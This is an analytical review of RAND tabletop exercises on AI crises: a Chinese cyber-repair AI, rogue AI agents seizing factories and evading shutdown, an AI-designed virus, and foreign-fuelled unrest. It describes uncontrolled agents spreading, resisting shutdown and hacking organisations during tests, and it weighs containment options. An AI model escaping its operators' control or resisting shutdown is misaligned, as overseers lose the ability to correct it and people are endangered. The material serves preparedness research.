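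The United States might also be wrong to blame China for the attacks. If an uncontrolled AI or a third party carried them out, an American strike would start a conflict with a country that had only patched its software. The strike could also damage the system that Chinese engineers would use to help find the culprit. In the invented example, raising the harm assigned to a mistaken strike from 100 points to 300 raises the confidence needed to justify striking from 74 to 89 per cent, even with LING MAO patching at full speed. The case for acting at once therefore depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be, which players had to guess.

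An attack would also reveal American methods. Cyber capabilities often lose their value once disclosed, because the target patches the flaw or finds another countermeasure. If the United States used its remaining access for sabotage, it would probably lose that access, and with it its best source of information about LING MAO. A player who wants both to learn more about the system and to attack it has to decide which matters more.

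All this assumes that the loss of access would be permanent. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarises research by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND that gives some reason to doubt this. They expect AI to help cyber defenders in the long term by easing the problems of scale and speed that now give attackers an edge. But they conclude that attackers will always retain some ability to penetrate networks, particularly with AI's help. US intelligence agencies would then face a bad period, perhaps lasting years, rather than a permanent loss of access. That would still be a serious loss, but it would justify taking much less risk than a permanent one would.

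Superiority in cyberspace also may not decide very much. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Past disappointments therefore shouldn't fully reassure the players. But they do suggest that anyone who claims LING MAO will shift the balance of power should be able to explain how China would turn access to networks into a political or military result.

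Some of RAND's later work examines the same temptation more broadly. RAND's game Breakwater explores when AI competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they will take. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) warns that such preventive attacks could lead to armed conflict and potentially catastrophic escalation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

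Resilience is the easiest of these to apply to Cyber Surprise, because the United States could strengthen its own banks and telephone networks without China's agreement. Restraint is harder because the United States would have to leave LING MAO alone while it closed off American access, and trust China not to use its new security to attack.

### What players needed to know about both sides' systems

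Players lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed.

The people playing the president's cabinet know so little about American technology because private companies build the leading American models and may not have released their most capable systems. Officials could ask the companies, but they would then have to check what each company claims about its own system, a problem that also arises in the second turn of Two Moonshots.

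The players' advice could change completely depending on how close American models are to LING MAO. If an American company had an equally good model, the government could use it to secure American networks. The United States would still lose access to China's networks, but China would begin to lose access to American ones too, so sabotage would look less necessary. If American models were two years behind, players would have a much stronger reason to worry about the next attack, and perhaps to steal LING MAO.

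Players would also want to know whether LING MAO can attack as well as repair, and whether it works on every kind of software or only on products that China's engineers know well. A system that protected Chinese government email but not old industrial machinery would leave the United States with some access for years, so players would not need to decide anything within a week.

How quickly LING MAO can be fooled or overwhelmed would also matter, but American agencies could probably learn this only by testing the AI, and China might notice the tests.

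### Whom to tell, and how much

Players repeatedly argued for preparing plans in advance to protect critical infrastructure, manage economic disruption and coordinate with allies. Two of these tasks require the government to share what it knows, which is difficult when most of that information is secret.

Taiwan has the most urgent need for a warning about LING MAO. With one, Taiwanese engineers could look for the flaws that such a system would exploit, and officials could prepare for communications to fail during the typhoon. But to give a full warning, the United States would have to explain how it knew about LING MAO, which might also reveal how deeply American agencies had penetrated Chinese networks. And because Chinese hackers target Taiwan so persistently, anything Taiwanese officials knew might reach Beijing.

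Allies would also want to know how sure the United States was that China was responsible. A government that joined in accusing Beijing, or supported retaliation, would share the consequences if the accusation was false. Washington could show its allies the evidence and risk exposing its sources, or ask them to trust its judgment. If it kept quiet about the uncertainty to win their support, they might be much less willing to help in the next crisis.

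An intelligence agency that knows of a flaw in a widely used product can keep it secret, to keep exploiting it abroad, or tell the manufacturer, so that everyone can fix it. LING MAO makes secrecy less valuable. When the United States loses access to a Chinese system because someone has patched a particular flaw, that is evidence that China now knows about the flaw. China could use it against any American bank that runs the same product. Keeping the flaw secret would then gain the agency little and might expose the bank to large losses. Officials could therefore use the record of lost access to decide which flaws to fix at home, starting with those in the products that American banks and telephone companies use most.

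The public would be the hardest audience, because people whose bank had stopped working would ask who did it. A president who blamed China on television would find it hard to accept a different answer two weeks later. Saying that the government didn't yet know would be accurate and would keep more options open, but it might look weak and invite guesses from people with less information.

Other exercises have exposed a similar lack of preparation. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, put American policymakers through fictional crises that began with a deadly cyberattack. According to Harding and Dickson's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, the policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. This makes it less likely that players in Cyber Surprise struggled only because LING MAO was an exotic invention.

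RAND had already urged the government, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), to have plans ready for contingencies such as a technological surprise in which China gets ahead. Another RAND paper, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), offers guiding questions for choosing among responses, which range from diplomacy and law enforcement to military action. It recommends bringing more AI expertise into government and making critical infrastructure more resilient, both of which would be no-regret options in Cyber Surprise.

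### How LING MAO compares with real systems

AI that is good at breaking into computers already exists. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) bases its title's conclusion on a comparison of AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations. The researchers also found that the agents had become too capable for the simpler settings that evaluators used before, and they therefore recommend tests against active defenders. These tests are more complex and expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that breaks into an undefended test network may do much worse when somebody is watching for it.

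LING MAO specialises in repair, which uses many of the same skills as attack, since an engineer has to find a flaw before fixing it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI could transform American defences by letting them detect attacks, evaluate vulnerabilities and make repairs at machine speed. This is very close to what LING MAO does for China. If the United States followed that advice successfully, Chinese intelligence agencies could start losing their access to American systems and, like RAND's players, have to decide whether to use it before it disappears.

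The scenario differs from reality mainly in who is ahead. CSIS treats the new frontier models as something China has to match, and reports that most assessments expect it to do so in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. RAND's players had to imagine China with a clear lead in cyber AI, but they could face similar choices without one. A Chinese model somewhat behind the best American one could still close off American access if China used it widely while the United States didn't use its own.

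Such a model is difficult to use widely. A repair protects a network only after somebody installs it, and operators of power stations or hospitals may want weeks of testing before they change working software. Fixing a flaw also does not necessarily remove an intruder who has already used it. For American access to vanish as quickly as it does in the scenario, China would need an AI that could find and fix the flaws, and the authority and organisation to install the repairs across thousands of networks and search them for intruders.

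## Robot Insurgency: an attack traced to uncontrolled AI agents

In Cyber Surprise, an AI that has escaped its operators' control is one of several possible explanations for the attacks. In Robot Insurgency, it is the correct explanation, but players do not know this during the first turn.

The attackers in this scenario are AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and can act on computer systems without a person approving each step. RAND designed the scenario to cover both a large cyberattack carried out with AI and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. RAND treated the two dangers as related because an uncontrolled agent, being software, would have to act through computer networks, at least at first. Officials might therefore need many of the same tools for both.

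The team deliberately emphasised loss of control. Smith and colleagues concede that it is unclear how this risk might appear, but justify the choice on the grounds that people often say the harm could be large.

### The first turn: 26 deaths and no known attacker

The attack hits cyber-physical systems, in which computers control machinery. The targets include autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world.

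The government is considering military options against any state that seems implicated. It is also considering shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents and limit the economic damage, so uncontrolled AI is a possibility from the start. Players must advise the president on how to act while there are several suspects, how to respond to the attack itself, and how to prevent another.

### The second turn: agents in the factories

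A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide and begun to act on their own, for example by taking control of factories. They are undermining economies, armed forces and societies. Their goals are unknown, and they do not communicate with the players.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts events like this into three grades. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than the economic threshold that US agencies use to define a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. Turn 2 is at least bounded. It is already strict if no one can remove the agents from the world's networks, and many players doubted that anyone could.

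RAND set the crisis in late 2025 or early 2026. Nothing on that scale happened then, but smaller incidents have occurred since. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The newspaper also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when one could happen.

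RAND ran the scenario four times over two months. All four groups played the Principals Committee, and two included current or former senior officials with direct experience of the jobs they were playing.

### Three suspects and three incompatible responses

All four groups discussed who had most likely carried out the attack, because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another. Players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would require an assertive U.S. response to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. A terrorist attack might call for a broad international coalition, preferably including China. An attack by a rogue AI agent, one that nobody controls, would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

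As Smith and colleagues explain, the president would find it very difficult to mobilise quickly against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while seeking deep collaboration with Beijing against an AI agent operating worldwide. The table below extends this reasoning to cases where the president guesses wrong.

| Response | If China did it | If terrorists did it | If a rogue agent did it |
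|---|---|---|---|
| **Prepare to fight China** | Suits the threat | Alienates a country the coalition needs | Makes joint action against the agent very difficult |
| **Build a coalition that includes China** | Gives the attacker a place in the investigation | Suits the threat | Helps, but may be too slow |
| **Lock down networks with China** | Shows the attacker how American defences work | Stops some attacks but may not find the terrorists | Suits the threat |

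Two of the three explanations, terrorists and a rogue AI agent, call for working with China. The most urgent question is therefore whether the Chinese government carried out the attack. If China were ruled out, the president could begin to respond before knowing who was responsible. Distinguishing terrorists from a rogue agent would still matter, but some of the same first steps would help against either. Determining whether China did it is a little easier than identifying the culprit, but it is still hard. Beijing would presumably deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, and a failure to find evidence of Chinese involvement would not prove there was none.

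The mistakes also differ in how easily the president could reverse them. If American forces moved towards Taiwan, Chinese forces would probably respond, and both sides might stay deployed even if the president apologized a week later. The United States would then need help in turn 2 from a government it had just threatened. But cooperating with a guilty China could be just as serious a mistake if Beijing used the delay to seize Taiwan. A player who expects an invasion of Taiwan soon has reason to fear that mistake more, even if she thinks a rogue agent is the more likely culprit.

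The responses may conflict less at first than players thought. A president can call Beijing while quietly raising the readiness of American forces. The responses conflict severely once the United States mobilises openly or gives Chinese engineers information about its networks. This is a reason to begin with small, reversible steps.

However, every group wanted to know whether more attacks were coming and how bad they could be. Players said this uncertainty would sway them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. The pressure to act would therefore be strong in the first days, when the government knew least about whom to act against. Analysts could relieve some of this pressure without identifying the attacker, by working out which flaw the attack had exploited and how many other American systems shared it.

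### Whose agent is it?

Blaming an attack on a rogue AI agent is an incomplete explanation, because somebody built the agent. Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, an essay by a scholar of technology law and ethics, argues that only humans go rogue, not AI agents. Developers who do not specify the limits of what software may do should expect it to pursue every available option for achieving its goal. The essay objects that the word "rogue" makes a company's failure look unavoidable.

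Players also asked for a reliable way to establish the origin or owner of an AI agent, and for a way to tell whether its attack was accidental or intentional. The answers could matter even after players learn in turn 2 that nobody controls the agents. If the agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the United States would have a grievance against China but urgently need the laboratory's engineers, who would know the system best. If they escaped from an American company, US officials might have to tell Beijing that American software was taking over Chinese factories, and Chinese leaders might not believe that it was an accident.

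Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a similar distinction between accidental and adversarial incidents. He recommends automated circuit breakers that cut off a system without waiting for a decision in accidental incidents, and measures that escalate gradually in adversarial ones. A government that could not tell the two apart would not know which response to use, so the players' request for this kind of analysis seems well founded.

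Identifying the AI used in an attack may not identify the attacker. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three later exercises in the Day After format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Tracing those attacks to FlowGPT would identify the tool and its owner, but not the criminals.

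Smith and colleagues note that the US government would have limited ability to monitor an AI's behaviour and would need information from the owners or operators of the affected networks to trace the attack. In all four runs, several players wanted the government to invest in analysing and attributing AI-enabled attacks quickly.

### Measures that suit any culprit

Players also looked for no-regret options, and they identified three:

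- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including the systems that commanders use to communicate and give orders
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

These measures make sense whoever is responsible, but they have drawbacks. Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who uses it, which could include hospitals and banks, and the government might later find that the attacker had never been inside. Strengthening defences is safer but takes time, so it would mostly help a country that had started before the crisis. Beijing might also misread a sudden effort to protect American military communications as preparation for war. The plans for neutralising machines have the fewest drawbacks, because the government could write them now and would cause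 damage only if it carried them out.

### Deciding what to switch off

Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines and protect critical infrastructure from further attack. They doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, and they did not know which systems were most at risk. They therefore asked for ways to shut down only specific systems.

Even for a targeted shutdown, officials would first need to know which cyber-physical systems are in use in the country and where. They would then have to identify the most dangerous ones and contact the companies that make, sell or operate them. Many of the robots may be imports, so some of those companies would be foreign. The companies would need a way to turn their machines off, and hospitals, factories and utilities would need manual backups to keep essential services going. If any of this was missing, a presidential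 shutdown order could have little effect.

Some players thought the off switch would have to be physically part of the machine, presumably because an agent that had taken over a robot's software could ignore a shutdown command sent over the internet. But someone would have to go to each machine to use the switch, which would be slow with thousands of vehicles. A remote switch would be faster but less reliable, and it would give attackers another target, since anyone who took control of it could stop every connected machine.

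When players in two runs discussed what the government could have done before the crisis, they raised concerns about security and civil rights and questioned whether it could work with so many manufacturers. A government that can disable private vehicles in an emergency could also violate civil rights by disabling them during a protest. Congress could limit this power by law, but officials would still need to be able to act within hours.

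Players had the same difficulty with infrastructure, on a larger scale. They wanted a list of vulnerable systems to unplug before the attacker reached them. They did not understand well what needed defending, so they started with the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors. Those sectors are too broad for a shutdown list. "Energy", for example, does not identify which power stations share a vulnerable controller or which hospitals would lose electricity.

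Players knew that their emergency measures would have large social and economic side effects, but they could not estimate them. Turning off a city's water pumps to protect them would leave residents without water, just as a successful attack would. The shutdown makes sense only if it is shorter than the outage an attack would cause, or if the attack would have damaged the pumps. So players wanted a playbook for targeted shutdowns that would avoid catastrophic effects on US residents, and an analysis of the effectiveness and side effects of each emergency measure.

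In turn 2, every group thought the agents had probably compromised critical infrastructure so badly that operators might not be able to recover it easily. Players also asked for backup systems that could replace compromised ones in areas such as finance, food and health care. Many of these backups would also be useful after a storm or an ordinary criminal attack, so they are better candidates for no-regret spending than isolating data centres. The backups would have to stay disconnected until needed, because otherwise the agents could infect them too.

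### Understanding the agents and fighting back

In turn 2, players heard nothing from the agents, so they had to infer the agents' goals from their actions. Many different goals could lead an agent to seize a factory. Players said they needed to better understand a rogue AI's motivations and psychology, partly so that they could communicate with it. An agent that is taking over factories because its instructions were careless might stop if somebody corrected them, but one that expects people to shut it down might treat any message as a trick.

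Players wanted to capture copies of the agents and study them, which would require the government to analyse AI models much faster than it can now. Some suggested building this capability inside government, while others preferred a partnership that could bring in AI companies at short notice. Much of the relevant talent works in the private sector, and the companies may have more advanced tools. But a company whose own model might have escaped would have a conflict of interest, which is an argument for keeping at least some of the expertise in government.

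All four groups also wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Players asked for rules of engagement because they faced a new kind of opponent that existed mainly in cyberspace. Officials might have to decide questions that existing concepts leave unsettled, such as whether the military could destroy a privately owned data centre on American soil and what it could do about one in a neutral country.

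In every run, at least some players argued that the United States would probably need its own AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks. They wanted a plan for continuing to develop and deploy defensive AI during a crisis. This would be hard to combine with the other emergency measures, because developers need the large data centres, electricity and working networks that players were proposing to isolate or unplug. A useful plan would have to specify in advance which computing facilities to protect and how their operators could tell that the uncontrolled agents had not already got in.

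### Talking to China, companies and the public

By turn 2, every group considered international cooperation vital, and players specifically wanted it to include China. They wanted a back channel with Beijing on rogue AI, set up beforehand so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the threat. They also wanted diplomatic plans ready for quick use against either a hostile state or a rogue agent, because such arrangements would be hard to make in the time the scenario allowed.

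Players also strongly feared that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for flexible ways to deter this. In principle, the United States could deter China while asking for its help, but the same Chinese officials would be watching both efforts. Moving ships towards Taiwan as a warning could convince them that the request for help was a trick. If a back channel already existed, the United States could use it to explain the ship movements, although Beijing might not believe the explanation.

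The players' plans for turn 2 required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Officials might be unable to reach the people they needed or, worse, might receive convincing messages from the agents. This group asked for secure communications that would not depend on the ordinary networks. The problem seems just as important for the other groups, whose plans also relied on coordination.

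Two groups considered the public. In turn 1 they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their preferred response. In turn 2 they also asked what people might do to protect themselves. Some players thought the threat serious enough to justify something like civil defence, in which civilians might destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to resolve the crisis and make the damage worse.

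Neither group settled the argument, though both agreed that the government would need effective public messages whichever policy it chose. Each side had a good case. If officials could not shut down a delivery robot remotely, its owner might be the only person able to stop it. But the owner could not tell whether the robot was infected, and people told to destroy robots might attack a hospital's machines as well as their own. A narrower instruction, such as disconnecting a device or removing its battery, might achieve much of the same result with less damage, if the government could still reach people to give it.

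Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised some of these points:

| Runs | What players raised |
|---|---|
| All four | Who carried out the attack; whether more attacks were coming; whether a wide shutdown was feasible; how to attack the agents; backups for critical infrastructure; cooperation with other countries, including China; AI for cyber defence |
| Two | The public's reaction and what to tell people; security and civil rights objections to shutdown switches |
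| One | Secure communications; rapid attack analysis as part of a wider investment in cyber defence |

They give no count for several others, including the request for rules of engagement and the wish to understand the agents' motives.

### Whether any response could have worked

Many players thought current U.S. capabilities would not be enough to deal with the cyberattack. Smith and colleagues report that players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue agent was responsible, because the agents had spread so widely. Removing them from most of the world's networks might achieve little if the remaining copies could spread again. Countries would therefore have to coordinate to clean up their systems at roughly the same time, using communications that the agents might be able to read.

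RAND's design choices partly account for this pessimism. In the scenario, the agents spread worldwide within a week. If they had reached only three data centres, players might have considered the problem manageable. The runs are therefore weak evidence of how likely an uncontrollable spread is. They are better evidence that experienced people, when faced with such a spread, could not think of a convincing way to reverse it.

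Vermeer, who worked on the Robot Insurgency report, later examined three of the most extreme responses to a rogue AI in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). A country could in principle use any of them quickly and without anyone else's agreement. They are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area; a global shutdown of the internet; and "tool AI", specialised AI that people would deploy against the rogue system.

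According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the analysis found none of the three options reliable. All had very uncertain effects, serious collateral damage and great practical obstacles, and the options risked provoking nuclear retaliation. The internet's distributed structure also makes a complete shutdown nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences. This weakens the case for the most drastic idea players had brainstormed, an electromagnetic pulse, which could destroy the power and water systems the government was trying to save while copies of the agents survived elsewhere.

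Less extreme incidents may be easier to handle. Gruetzemacher sorts loss-of-control incidents that people can still manage into three classes of severity, so that the response can be proportionate. He also observes that researchers have worked extensively on preventing loss of control but very little on how to respond once it happens. The players similarly believed that their own government had neither thought through the shutdown plan they wanted nor built the capabilities for it.

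Prevention is the obvious alternative if a late response is unlikely to work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger protection for the techniques behind AI models and for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also recommends that governments and developers foster a strong safety culture and build security into systems from the start. These measures could stop some agents from escaping or reaching people who would misuse them, but they would not help much with an agent that had already escaped, so they add to the players' list rather than replace it.

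The runs also do not show which items on that list would help most. Smith and colleagues planned to test this by changing the scenario. In future runs, players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or the country might already have invested in protecting its infrastructure. RAND might also give players a finished playbook and ask them to criticise it. If a group that knew who was responsible in turn 1 still could not agree on a response, attribution would look less important than the first four runs suggest. If players could name the culprit but still had no way to shut anything down, better analysis alone would not solve their problem.

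### Loss of control in RAND's later games

RAND's later synthesis on loss of control combines 26 games played up to February 2026. They used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and one about the geopolitics of energy on the Korean Peninsula. None of the games used Robot Insurgency, so the synthesis does not add to the four runs of that scenario.

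The researchers still emphasized preparation, distinguishing what institutions need to do beforehand from the decisions likely to matter most once a loss of control has begun. Robot Insurgency players had made the same distinction in practice when they asked for tools that nobody could build in a week.

The synthesis differs from Robot Insurgency mainly in its broader scope. Robot Insurgency treats loss of control as a national security emergency, in which federal officials try to stop a technical failure from damaging the economy and society. The synthesis considers a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. It is also meant for corporate leaders and civil society organisations, not only policymakers. The wider audience is appropriate because officials in Robot Insurgency repeatedly wanted to shut down machines they didn't own. A company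 that had already decided when to disconnect its robots could act before the Principals Committee reached a decision.

Two of the scenarios concern energy outside the United States, so it is harder to treat the response as an American decision. An AI system that disrupted a European electricity grid could affect several governments, and the United States might be only one of the parties they consulted.

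RAND's synthesis and its other reports may draw on the same sessions, so adding up their totals would probably count some games twice. The report on economic and societal impacts also covers 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, and includes the Business and Civil Society scenario, as the synthesis does. The report on European games covers 17, played between October 2025 and February 2026.

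Cyber Surprise offers the clearest comparison between the synthesis and Robot Insurgency, because players in both scenarios face attacks they cannot attribute. In Cyber Surprise, the United States loses access to Chinese networks while it investigates, which tempts players to strike China early. In Robot Insurgency, the agents spread while the United States investigates, and the quickest way to slow them may be to ask China for help. Officials who followed a rule such as "act before the opportunity disappears" would therefore move towards confrontation in one crisis and cooperation in the other, and in the first days they might not know which crisis they faced.

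## Scenarios of an AI-made virus, foreign-fuelled unrest and mass job loss

Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down the infected machines. RAND has also run games about a pandemic, violent unrest and mass unemployment, harms that would continue after the machines were off.

### Viral Uplift: an accident during a weapons race

In this scenario, someone uses AI models to create a new virus. It escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues drew their 119 participants from senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

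Players have to deal with the disease and the weapons race at the same time, and helping with one can worsen the other. Doctors fighting a pandemic want laboratories everywhere to share what they learn about the virus, but officials trying to prevent the next weapon may want to keep some of it secret. Players' recommendations depended on four key issues, including the tension between security and progress in science and commerce.

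Players also had to consider where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence might lie, including what a rival would need to do before the United States retaliated and which American responses would make the crisis worse. A threat of retaliation may persuade a government not to release a virus on purpose, but it can't prevent an accident, except perhaps by making governments less willing to run dangerous programmes. The threat could even do harm, because a government that expected others to treat an accidental release as an attack might hide it and delay other countries' response.

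The virus scenario goes beyond what scientists have publicly done. RAND's 2026 podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* describes an experiment earlier that year in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, but these infect bacteria, not people.

### How much AI helps an attacker

Players also had to judge whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. A force multiplier makes capable groups more effective, so the threat comes mostly from groups that intelligence agencies already watch. A game changer would let people who could never make biological weapons before do so, or let experts make far worse ones than they could alone. The government might then face many more potential attackers, most of whom it doesn't know about.

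Specialists disagree about this too. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks essay by a researcher in AI-accelerated bioengineering, reports that some expect AI to invent a virus that destroys civilisation, while others expect it to add nothing to what the best human experts can do. The essay takes a middle position, arguing that AI tools already help moderately skilled people with some tasks, but that an attacker would still need physical supplies that governments and companies can control. It concludes that defence depends mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI.

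That is closer to the "force multiplier" view, at least for the next few years. It would also make preparation easier, because governments already know much about how to fight ordinary pandemics.

### Restricting models or pursuing people

Players disagreed about whether it is more useful to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people and governments that might misuse them.

Players who consider AI a game changer are attracted to restricting models because a restriction applies to every user, including people no intelligence agency has heard of. But it also applies to scientists working on vaccines, and it doesn't work on models that developers have already published for anyone to download. An attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers and held its own tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference,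 praises Anthropic for trying to reduce these risks but warns that other companies may be less responsible.

Pursuing particular actors leaves most researchers alone and can work even if the actor's model is beyond the government's reach. But the government has to know whom to pursue. The War on the Rocks essay mentions five cases Anthropic disclosed in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The people responsible for the accident in Viral Uplift may never have intended to attack anyone, so they may not have looked like a threat.

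RAND's later biosecurity strategy, published in August, suggests that the right approach depends on the actor (RAND, 2026). It argues that cutting off access to materials and information may be enough to stop an individual with little money or expertise. A well-funded group or a state can get round such barriers, so the government has to make an attack more costly or make the attacker more likely to be caught. Both kinds of actor are seeking weapons in Viral Uplift, so a player who chose only one approach would address only part of the problem.

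The strategy consists of nine measures:

- three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools
- one expands the screening of customers and products in the biological supply chain
- three try to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks
- two look for misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

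The measures against misuse combine the two approaches players argued about by using activity on the models to find the people misusing them. One odd request to one AI company may mean nothing, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that signals which look ambiguous separately can form a recognisable pattern together. No single company or agency sees all the signals, so companies and agencies would need a shared system. They would probably also need new legal rules, because companies would be passing on information about customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

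Several of the measures become less effective if the United States acts alone. Players would get little help from existing international arrangements. NTI says institutions such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, lack the necessary capabilities and aren't agile enough.

### Why players put early warning first

Players judged that the most important capability to develop was better early warning and biological surveillance, which means monitoring for signs that a disease is spreading.

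Their doubts about controlling AI help explain this choice, since a government that can't keep the technology from everyone who might misuse it has to prepare for an outbreak. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report by Shenk and colleagues, the exercises suggested that advanced AI capabilities probably can't be contained. Players consistently prioritized resilience instead, including more medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies and better threat detection.

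Early warning is also useful regardless of who made the virus or whether they meant to release it. It would help in a natural outbreak too, which makes it a no-regret option. Restricting AI models, by contrast, has drawbacks even if nobody tries to misuse them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that infections double every five days and officials notice the disease once 8,000 people have caught it. If better surveillance had alerted them 15 days (three doublings) sooner, only 1,000 people would have been infected at that point. If infections doubled every three days, the number would have been 250. An early warning therefore helps more when a virus spreads faster, provided officials act on it quickly.

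A new virus is harder to detect than a familiar one because tests for known diseases may miss it. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* models three systems intended to work for any pathogen. One starts from patients' symptoms, another from wearable-device readings, and a third samples the environment continuously. The study attributes limited investment in better surveillance to uncertainty about cost and performance and to complicated choices about implementation. Somebody therefore has to work out which version is worth the money before the government can buy what players put at the top of their list.

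The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group outside RAND, also calls for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance and diagnostics in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. This supports the players' choice but doesn't confirm that surveillance should come first, because the commission asks for medical countermeasures and better attribution too, among other measures.

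The ranking probably also reflects the scenario. Players faced a pandemic already under way, and most people in that position would wish for an earlier warning. If they had faced a plot that police could still stop, they might have put intelligence first. Players did ask for more intelligence and counterintelligence, and for ways to monitor the spread of biological weapons. Those capabilities address the weapons race. Disease surveillance can't do much about that race because it detects a weapon only after it has been released.

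The US government may have become less prepared since some of these games. According to a Washington Post report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI and the New Age of Bioweapon* in August 2026, the administration's biodefence team has shrunk and its new safeguards are behind schedule.

### Societal Warfare: anger that China can use

Early warning would also help against a foreign influence campaign, but such a campaign is harder to recognise than a disease because it can look like ordinary political anger.

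RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs a coordinated information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and worries about its safety. It then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, acted as members of the Principals Committee.

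Players concluded that China's messages succeeded because recipients already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. In a hypothetical case, a woman who has lost her call-centre job to an AI system would not need to be persuaded that AI has harmed her. A foreign campaign might only have to tell her that thousands of people feel the same way and are meeting outside a data centre on Saturday. If the messages were true, fact-checkers would have nothing to correct.

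Distrust also weakens the government's response. If officials announce that China is behind the protests, people who already think the government protects AI companies may take it as an excuse to ignore them. Even an accurate announcement could make the protests grow. Removing fake accounts would reduce the number of messages but wouldn't help the woman find work.

The games are weak evidence about how a real public would behave. RAND wrote the campaign's success into the scenario, so players were explaining a fictional outcome, and nobody tested the messages on their intended audience. Some of the unrest might have happened without China. If people are already angry, it is difficult to say how much a foreign campaign adds, and a government that blamed China for all of the unrest would overlook its citizens' own grievances.

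RAND recommends treating public trust as a national security priority. It suggests retraining workers, strengthening communities, teaching people about AI and obtaining credible safety commitments from AI companies. Treating trust this way could lead a government to see critics of AI as a security threat. Some distrust is also reasonable. A foreign campaign could do a lot of damage just by repeating the news that AI companies' own models had hacked into other organisations during tests. Making the companies' commitments credible therefore seems more useful than trying to improve the public's opinion of them.

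### Protest, propaganda or attack

Attribution was slow in these games, as in Robot Insurgency, but for a different reason. Players could not easily distinguish protest from foreign influence, cyber intrusion or physical attack, so they struggled to decide on a response in time.

Suppose that someone sets fire to a data centre after a large protest. The arsonist may be a Chinese agent, an American encouraged by Chinese messages, or an American who has never seen those messages. The police could investigate all three cases in the same way, but the president would have good reason to retaliate against China only if Beijing had some part in the fire. A response that suits an attack by a Chinese agent might also be far too strong for inflammatory posts. Officials would therefore need to know both who set the fire and what had influenced that person.

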